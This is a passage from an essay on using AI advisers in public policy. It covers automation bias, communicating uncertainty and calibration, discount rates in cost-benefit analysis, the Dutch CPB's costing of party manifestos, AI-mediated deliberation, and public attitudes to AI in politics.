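Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for both problems in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so they showed no sign of special deference to machines. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively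 stereotyped ethnic minority.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither problem. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist this bias, but they may do so only after a serious failure.

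These participants saw only a prediction, which is easier to resist than an argument. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17 percent of students and a conversation persuaded 42 percent. The Dutch results therefore offer only weak reassurance about officials who use chatbots.

Trust may also affect whether people check the advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its verdicts and reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so the correlation may partly reflect participants who read the evidence, found mistakes and then lost trust.

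All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, which was one click away on the same screen. In earlier studies, most people didn't open evidence when they had to follow a link to another website. A ministry that wants its officials to check an AI adviser's sources should therefore put the relevant passages beside the advice.

### Ranges and vague words

Stating how uncertain advice is seems an obvious way to reduce over-reliance on it, but many experts fear that doing so would cost them the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* by giving people short texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some texts contained only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others added a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying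 that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Over four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the figure, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where readers saw different versions of a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the official rate of 3.9% did not significantly change their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

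Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. In a second study in Britain, giving ranges also did little to reduce trust in projections of future deaths. This is encouraging because most advice to governments is about the future. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which giving a range of predicted deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists.

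Readers may keep trusting a figure given with a range partly because they don't take in what the range means. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed. Some people also react badly to any range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports studies in which between 25 and 49 percent of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

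### Single numbers in official forecasts

Governments often want a single number. The economist Charles Manski uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can verify. One of his main examples is from March 2010, when the Congressional Budget Office estimated that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to a new law, but the office gave no range.

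The office had a reason to give a single figure, since Congress's budget rules require one. The estimate for the 2017 Republican tax cuts was within 3 percent of the limit, so a range would probably have straddled it, and a voting rule needs a definite answer. Manski suggests keeping a single figure for the rules and publishing a low and a high estimate beside it. Politicians may not welcome ranges. In a story that Manski repeats, President Lyndon Johnson replied "Ranges are for cattle" when his economist offered him one.

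Confident estimates can also conflict. In the 1990s, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that treating heavy users was by far the cheapest way to reduce American cocaine use, while researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses found that intercepting shipments was cost-effective. A National Research Council committee under Manski concluded that neither study was sound enough to guide policy. Until then, each side of the debate could quote an exact figure and had little reason to admit that the answer was unknown.

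The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took a different approach and gave ordinary words fixed meanings. Its main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The panel also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well the evidence agrees. This separates the probability of an outcome from the strength of the evidence for that probability.

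Many readers don't use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definitions of probability terms such as "likely". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from the panel's reports in 24 countries and found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meaning. An AI adviser could easily include numbers in every answer.

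### Calibration

A stated probability is useful only if it is related to what happens. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events that it gives a 70 percent chance will happen.

Suppose 100 towns lie along a river, and 20 of them will flood this winter. Three advisers forecast the chance of a flood in each town:

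| Adviser | Forecast | Towns given this forecast | Towns that flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B | 5% | 80 | 4 |
| B | 80% | 20 | 16 |
| C | 5% | 80 | 12 |
| C | 80% | 20 | 8 |

Advisers A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful because its forecasts separate the safer towns from the more dangerous ones. Adviser C gives the same forecasts as B but is badly overconfident. When it gives a town a 5 percent chance of flooding, the real chance is 15 percent. A mayor would need a record of many forecasts to tell B from C.

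Training can make an AI system's confidence more or less accurate. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after its initial training on text, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual tests for some of this overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75 percent sure.

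AI systems that match professional forecasters on short-term questions must be fairly well calibrated on those questions, but they may not be well calibrated on the effects of a new law.

People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants accepted 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones. Explaining why the AI was unsure did not significantly change how often they relied on it.

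More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the model's least certain words made people agree with it more. Scoring each step of its reasoning led them to check less elsewhere, perhaps because the scores looked like checks already done by someone else. No format reliably made their answers more accurate.

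*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept an AI's advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

People disagree about what an AI's stated confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and percentages slightly changed people's opinion of an answer, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

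### A decision that a range leaves open

Suppose a town on the river can spend €10 million on preparations that would prevent the entire €100 million loss from a flood. If the probability of a flood is *p*, not preparing costs €100 million × *p* on average, so preparing is cheaper whenever *p* is above 10 percent.

Calibration has a large effect on these costs. If all 100 towns followed adviser A, which can't tell them apart, they would all prepare, at a total cost of €1 billion. If they followed adviser B, 20 towns would prepare and four unprepared towns would flood, for a total of €600 million. If they followed adviser C, which is overconfident, 12 unprepared towns would flood and the total would be €1.4 billion, €400 million more than with adviser A.

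Now suppose the best adviser available can only say that one town's chance of flooding is between 5 and 20 percent. The threshold of 10 percent falls inside that range:

| True probability | Cost of preparing | Average cost of not preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €10 million | €5 million |
| 20% | €10 million | €20 million |

Preparing could cost €5 million more than it is worth on average, while not preparing could cost €10 million more on average than preparing. A mayor who wanted to limit the worst possible mistake would prepare. A mayor who treated every probability in the range as equally likely would also prepare, since the midpoint is 12.5 percent, but the expected gain would be only €2.5 million. A mayor who needed the same money for a collapsing school might reasonably decide not to prepare.

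If the adviser had given a single figure of 9 percent, the mayor would probably not have prepared, whereas a figure of 12 percent would have led the mayor to prepare. Both figures are within the range that the evidence supports. By choosing one, the adviser would have settled, without anyone noticing, a question about risk that the mayor should answer.

Sometimes every figure in a range supports the same choice. If the adviser's range were 15 to 30 percent, the town should prepare whatever the exact figure. The threshold also depends on values. If residents thought that deaths would make a flood as bad as losing €250 million, the threshold would fall to 4 percent, and the town should prepare even at the bottom of the original range. If preparing meant closing the harbour all winter and cost €25 million, the threshold would be 25 percent and the town should not prepare.

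An adviser could also avoid being wrong by giving ranges too wide to guide a decision. Officials can test for this by keeping records of forecasts and outcomes. About nine in ten of an adviser's 90 percent ranges for quantities such as costs should contain the true value. Among advisers that pass this test, the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

### Doubt as a reason to delay

Publishing a range of estimates gives an argument to anyone who wants the government to do nothing. By the early 1950s, several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, stressing disagreement among scientists and promising more research. In 1964 the US surgeon general concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but the companies kept disputing the evidence. One company's internal memo from 1969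 included the line "Doubt is our product." A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

Opponents of climate policy used similar tactics. In the early 2000s the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. ExxonMobil publicly emphasised the uncertainty of climate models, but Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that most of the global warming projections the company's own scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 proved accurate.

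AI could make this tactic much cheaper. The tobacco companies had to pay for years of research to keep the argument going. A company today could ask a chatbot for every limitation of every study behind a proposed rule and within minutes have a well-written list in which every item might be true.

Admitting doubt seems to make people less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19 if they had read how uncertain the benefit was. Their reluctance may be reasonable, since weak evidence of a benefit is a good reason to make less effort.

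However, people who argue for delay often mistakenly treat the threshold for acting as close to 100 percent. In the flood example, preparing makes sense if the chance of a flood is above 10 percent, so the fact that a flood is far from certain isn't a reason to wait. Smokers in 1954 didn't need proof either, because even a moderate chance that cigarettes caused cancer was a good reason to stop. Greater uncertainty can also strengthen the case for acting. If new evidence widened the town's range from 5–20 percent to 5–40 percent, the case for preparing would usually be stronger, though an opponent could still quote the 5 percent.

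Warning people about the tactic in advance helps somewhat. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 20 points. The gain disappeared when people also read a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed. A short warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

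The experiment measured beliefs about scientists within a single session, so it doesn't show that such warnings would keep a policy in place. Warnings can also make an honest adviser less persuasive, as happened with ChatGPT when people read that it was politically biased.

Hiding uncertainty also has risks. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people heard a government representative describe how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and later learned that the vaccines worked less well than stated. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start. An adviser that gives a single confident figure may persuade people at first but lose much of its influence when the figure turns out to be wrong.

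A government can make doubt harder to exploit by publishing its threshold for acting along with the adviser's range. If the town announces that preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 10 percent, anyone who wants it to wait has to argue that the chance is lower, that preparing would cost more than €10 million, or that a flood would do less than €100 million of damage. Engineers, insurers and residents can then check those claims.

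## Leaving the choice with elected representatives and citizens

When a town publishes its threshold for acting, residents can argue about it. But if an AI adviser chose the threshold or the plans to compare, the adviser has already made part of the decision.

### Roles for an expert

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke (2012) imagines a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. A *pure scientist* would hand the visitor the government's dietary guidelines and take no further interest. A *science arbiter* would answer factual questions, such as which restaurants are open. An *issue advocate* would try to get the visitor to pick a particular restaurant. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* would describe the range of places to eat and leave the visitor to choose.

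Pure scientists are of little use to a government with a decision to make. Suppose a province asks an AI adviser about raising the sea dyke that protects a village. The adviser could take any of the other roles, depending on its instructions and the wording of the question:

| Role | What the AI adviser would write |
|---|---|
| Science arbiter | "A higher dyke would cost €100 million and prevent about €600 million of flood damage in 50 years' time." |
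| Issue advocate | "You should raise the dyke. These are the reasons, and these are the answers to the main objections." |
| Honest broker | "You could raise the dyke, restore the salt marsh in front of it, move the 40 lowest houses or review the matter in ten years. This is what each would cost, and who would pay." |

Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, also describes a *stealth issue advocate*, who presents a preference as if it were a scientific finding. An AI adviser would do this if it wrote that the evidence requires a higher dyke, because evidence about floods can't settle how much a province should spend on one village. Pielke thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but that stealth advocacy is the quickest way to politicise science.

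A chatbot can change roles from one question to the next. An official who asks for reasons to raise the dyke will get an advocate's answer. If the official pastes it into a briefing without the question, the minister may well mistake it for an arbiter's answer.

The right role also depends on the situation. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a debate about abortion law. People in the path of a tornado need somebody to tell them to get into the basement, and a balanced list of options would waste their time. Pielke compares an honest broker to a travel website, which lists what people could do without recommending what they should do. The comparison is a little flawed, since those sites also decide which hotels appear at the top of the page. Pielke accepts that a single expert can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, and recommends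 using committees. A province that consults only one AI system is also relying on a single adviser with biases and incomplete knowledge.

### Values hidden in the calculation

Even a complete list of options can favour one of them. The dyke costs €100 million now, and its benefits arrive in 50 years. To compare the two, the adviser needs a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which future money counts for less than present money. At a rate of 3 percent, €103 next year is worth €100 today.

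| Discount rate | Value today of preventing €600 million of damage in 50 years | Is the dyke worth €100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €365 million | Yes |
| 3% | €137 million | Yes |
| 4% | €84 million | No |
| 7% | €20 million | No |

The dyke is worth building only if the discount rate is below about 3.6 percent. The right rate depends partly on facts, such as what the province could earn by investing the money and how rich people will be in 50 years. But it also depends on how much the welfare of people who aren't born yet should count, which is an ethical question. An adviser that used 4 percent throughout could list every option fairly, make no mistakes and still have decided against the dyke.

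American climate policy shows how much such choices matter. The Obama administration estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would do about $50 of damage, at a discount rate of 3 percent. The first Trump administration used the same models and the same rate, but counted only damage inside the United States, which reduced the estimate to about $7. It also used a rate of 7 percent, which reduced the estimate to about $1. A rule that cost $20 for each tonne it prevented would pass a cost-benefit test under the first estimate and fail under the other two. Climate models can't determine whether Americans should pay to prevent damage in other countries.

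Bos and Teulings (2011), in *Evaluating election platforms*, give an example from economics. Ranking policies by their effect on national income treats free time as worthless, so a law that made everyone work on Saturdays would look like progress. Economists could put a price on leisure, but the public tends to think that isn't the economists' job. Bos and Teulings conclude that advisers should report the effects on income and leisure separately and let voters and politicians weigh them.

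They also doubt that facts and values separate cleanly. People on the left tend to explain high incomes by family background, and people on the right by effort. If people work harder when they believe effort determines income, and less hard when they don't, each side will find evidence for its view in the same data. An adviser estimating how much a tax rise would discourage work could not avoid favouring one side.

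The dyke problem has two fairly simple remedies. The adviser can report both its answer and the discount rate at which that answer would change. The provincial council can also set one rate for all its projects before anyone knows which will pass, so that nobody can choose the rate to suit a favourite project.

Some critics would abandon the honest broker altogether. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, a society of scholars who study science and technology, favours the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan". Such an analyst admits to serving particular interests but tries to help solve the common problem rather than narrow the choice. The villagers, the local farmers and the province's taxpayers could each have an AI adviser of this kind. This would be more honest than pretending that one system can represent them all, but it would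 work badly if only the taxpayers could afford a good adviser.

### Costing the parties' plans in the Netherlands

For 40 years, the Netherlands has separated calculating the effects of policies from choosing between them. Before most elections, the government's economic planning bureau, the CPB, works out what the parties' plans would do to public finances, jobs, household incomes and poverty. It uses the same methods and baseline for every party. It will analyse any proposal but doesn't recommend policies, according to JVI's *The Role of Independent Fiscal Institutions in Fiscal Frameworks*.

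The latest costing was CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), which came out in the month of the October 2025 election. These are some of its figures for the change in yearly public spending by 2030, in billions of euros:

| Plan | Health | Education | Defence | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | +16.1 | +1.1 | +3.1 | +30.4 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | +17.9 | +4.1 | +9.4 | +45.3 |
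| D66 (centre) | +8.7 | +6.2 | +9.4 | +49.4 |
| VVD (centre-right) | +6.4 | −0.4 | +9.4 | +20.6 |
| JA21 (right) | +6.7 | +3.0 | +7.1 | +24.3 |

A voter could learn from this that D66, the VVD and JA21 all meant to hold the growth in health spending to about half of what it would otherwise be, or less, which few parties would advertise. The CPB also calculated that the VVD's plans would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8 to 3.5 percent. DutchNews.nl's *Election watch* (2025) reports that one of the party's MPs accepted the figure and replied, "We are making different choices", which separated facts from values more clearly than is usual in politics.

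The figures remain useful after the election. In 2026 CPB and PBL analysed the coalition agreement between D66, the VVD and the Christian Democrats (CDA) at the parties' request (*Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*).

The usual criticism is that parties write policies to suit the model. JA21's manifesto promised to abolish the tax on flights, but the plans it sent to the CPB kept the tax. The manifesto set aside €12 billion for housing and infrastructure, while the version for the CPB set aside €500 million. The party's leader called the costing "a separate project". The bureau states that it costs the measures parties submit, not their manifestos, but a voter who saw only the headlines could easily miss this.

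Bos and Teulings, who both worked at the CPB, give a hypothetical example of a loophole. Most research suggests that slightly larger school classes save money and do little harm to learning. If a model applied this finding to increases of any size, a party could improve its results by proposing classes of 1,000 pupils. The CPB could make such loopholes harder to exploit by keeping its methods secret, but parties would then have to guess which policies it favoured. It publishes the methods instead, and Bos and Teulings consider an escape clause for abuses essential.

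It is unclear how common this is. Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink (2022), in *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*, found that more than a third of about 550 measures the CPB had analysed in advance appeared in the parties' plans for the 2021 election. The parties may have learned from good research or picked whatever scored well. The evaluation, which the CPB carried out itself, reports wide appreciation of the costing. However, the researchers invited 13 parties for interviews, including three that had declined to take part in the costing, and all seven that accepted had taken part.

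AI would make it much easier for even an honest party to write policies that suit a model, because the party could test 100 measures in a morning. Suppose none of those measures would create any jobs, and the model's estimate for each is typically off by 1,000 jobs in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ten best-scoring measures will appear to create about 17,000 jobs between them. The bureau could limit this by doing the final calculation with a model the parties hadn't been able to practise on. AI could also help voters by comparing each manifesto with what the party submitted. In JA21's case, it was journalists who discovered that the two differed.

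Some parties reject the exercise entirely. In 2025, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration PVV, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals stayed out, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Calculations*. Ten parties took part: GroenLinks-PvdA, the VVD, NSC, D66, BBB, the CDA, the SGP, the ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21. Together they held 99 of the 150 seats in the parliament elected in 2023, or 66 percent. In the ten costings up to 2021, the participating parties' share of seats had never been below 81 percent.

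DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) reports that a growing number of parties objected to the CPB's models as "neo liberal", and that a spokesman for the Party for the Animals told a newspaper that year, "Not everything of value can be expressed in money." Wynia's Week's *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21* criticises the bureau from the right, objecting that it assumes the same underlying economic growth for every party, so a party that expects its policies to raise long-term growth gets no credit for it.

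The PVV refused to take part in 2023 and won more seats than any other party. In 2011 Bos and Teulings had thought that parties could hardly refuse, because voters would conclude that the parties' sums didn't add up. They pointed to the PVV itself, which had taken part in 2010 and done well. An adviser that depends on politicians' cooperation can lose much of its influence once one of them shows that refusing doesn't lose votes.

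### AI as a mediator between citizens

The Dutch costing helps people choose between parties, but it doesn't help them talk to each other. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator they called the "Habermas machine". They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals.

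It works with groups of about five people. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then picks the statement with the broadest predicted support. The members criticise it, and the system writes a new version in response.

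More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points, equivalent to 4 people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. A virtual citizens' assembly, whose members resembled the British population, produced similar results.

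The human mediators were other participants, however, and a professional might have done better than the machine. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities would be too small to influence the statement even if the result affected them most. She also pointed out that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another, which might have built some empathy.

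A system that looks for statements people will endorse may also find vague ones. Ines and Paul, who disagreed about how to weigh losses from trade, could both endorse a statement that the government should seek a fair agreement, but they would still disagree about which agreement it should sign.

### Getting the losers to accept a decision

When people can't agree, somebody has to lose, and a democracy needs the losers to accept the result. Political scientists call this *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. The team included Bakker, who had worked on the Habermas machine.

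The researchers recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half of them first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other participants, arranged by how strongly they seemed to support the proposal. They could click on a person to read a short biography and hear recordings of that person describing relevant experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

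People who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood the decision better, by 0.77. They also respected the other participants more, though they weren't noticeably more curious about them or more eager to meet them. They were somewhat more willing to abide by the decision, by 0.34, but that result is less certain. Their support for the policies hardly changed, but the map seems to have made losing more acceptable.

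Those figures are for people who had not done the interview. Among those who had, the map raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. A government that asked thousands of citizens for their life stories and then decided against them could have the same problem. The comparison group had also seen only the proposal and the result, so almost any added information might have raised their trust.

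The most troubling thing about the experiment is that the researchers decided in advance that every participant would lose, and chose which people to put on the map so that the crowd appeared to disagree with whoever was looking at it. There were good scientific reasons for this, but the map increased people's trust in a majority that didn't exist. A dishonest government could use the same technique. A real version would need an independent body to confirm the votes and the selection of stories.

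### Simulated citizens

Fulay and colleagues placed people on the map by having a language model predict their opinions from the interviews. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time. Other researchers go further and build *simulations*, in which AI systems play the parts of thousands of people so that officials can see how a population might react to a policy.

Consulting a simulation instead of the people could reverse the result of a vote, even if the simulation is right about most individuals. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support a proposal, and a model misjudges 25 percent of the supporters but 10 percent of the opponents. It would classify 82 percent of citizens correctly, yet it would put support at 44 percent, and the proposal would lose.

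*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for governments and developers. First, they should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the underlying data partly reflects past discrimination. Second, they should not simulate people without involving them in choosing the scenarios and checking the results. Third, they should not simulate without accountability, which requires recording who made each important choice, having someone other than the client validate the model, and giving affected people a formal way to challenge its use.

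Luo and colleagues worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. An accurate model of how immigrants behave could help a city design better services for them, or help a government work out how to deport as many as possible. Involving the immigrants would give them some warning of the second use, but couldn't prevent it.

The proposal hasn't been tested, and parts of it go too far. Luo and colleagues would count any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People know a lot about their own lives, but they can be wrong about how they would respond to a policy that doesn't exist yet, so it would make more sense to investigate the disagreement. The accountability rules are easier to defend and would suit almost any AI adviser.

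### What the public will accept

People are wary even of AI that only gives advice. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed adults in Britain and Japan in November 2024. Participants rated their support for two uses of AI, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"):

| | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
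| AI or robots make decisions instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. In Britain, nearly four in five people rejected replacement outright, and almost half did the same for assistance. The distinction between advising and deciding mattered much more to the British than to the Japanese. British graduates were more supportive of assistance than other people were, and less supportive of replacement.

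In both countries, people who trusted their government were more willing to let politicians use AI for help. This is a problem for unpopular governments, which might hope that an AI adviser would lend them credibility. AI has improved a great deal in the two years since the survey, but voters still couldn't remove a more capable AI from office, so people who oppose replacing politicians on those grounds have no reason to change their minds.

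### Procedures compared

A government that wants AI advice without giving up the decision has several procedures to choose from. For the dyke, they would look like this:

| Procedure | What the province would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several options | Ask for at least four plans, including one from the project's opponents | Case studies, mostly without AI |
| Human first draft | Have its engineers write a plan before they consult the AI | Experiments with mixed results |
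| Named official | Announce who decides and will answer for the result | Laboratory experiments |
| Published reasons | Explain its decision whether or not it follows the advice | Some for rejections, little for acceptances |

The negotiators who used the RAINS model asked for a range of scenarios and chose a different kind of agreement from the one they had planned. The American cities that tested several new letters usually picked the best one. These cases are encouraging, but an adviser can also steer people through its choice of options, for example by listing its preferred plan between one that is far too expensive and one that is obviously inadequate. Letting opponents add a plan makes this harder.

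Writing a first draft should help officials notice when the AI's advice departs from their own judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. Taken together, these methods reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, though people disliked using them. But when Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists record a provisional diagnosis first, the radiologists agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Writing a first draft can therefore also make officials more likely to reject good advice. Nor does it reliably protect them from bad advice. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had all answered the questions themselves before the AI talked many of them out of correct answers.

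The Dutch costing is the closest thing to this procedure in national politics, because parties write the plans and a model tests them. Politicians still choose the goals, even if some of them write their plans with the model in mind.

Naming an official deals with the problem that Luo and colleagues describe, in which the developer, the client and the politician blame one another. There is some evidence that it also improves decisions. In a flight simulation, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people followed a faulty automated aid less often if they expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. But an official who lacks the time or authority to overrule the AI, for example because they have to approve 200 recommendations a day, is only there to take the blame.

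A duty to respond to advice usually applies only when the advice is rejected, and Britain's carbon budgets suggest that such a duty can help advice survive. But if the adviser is an AI system, a minister who must defend only rejections in writing has a reason to accept whatever the system recommends. Requiring published reasons for acceptances too would remove that incentive. There is little evidence that giving reasons would also satisfy the losing side. Some of the people Fulay and colleagues interviewed wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one asked for just "a sentence or two", but the experiment didn't test whether a stated reason would have raised their trust.

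An AI system can also write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds, so a written statement no longer proves that anybody thought the decision through. The province could require the official to defend the decision without the adviser's help at a public meeting in the village, where someone would probably ask why the province had used a discount rate of 4 percent.
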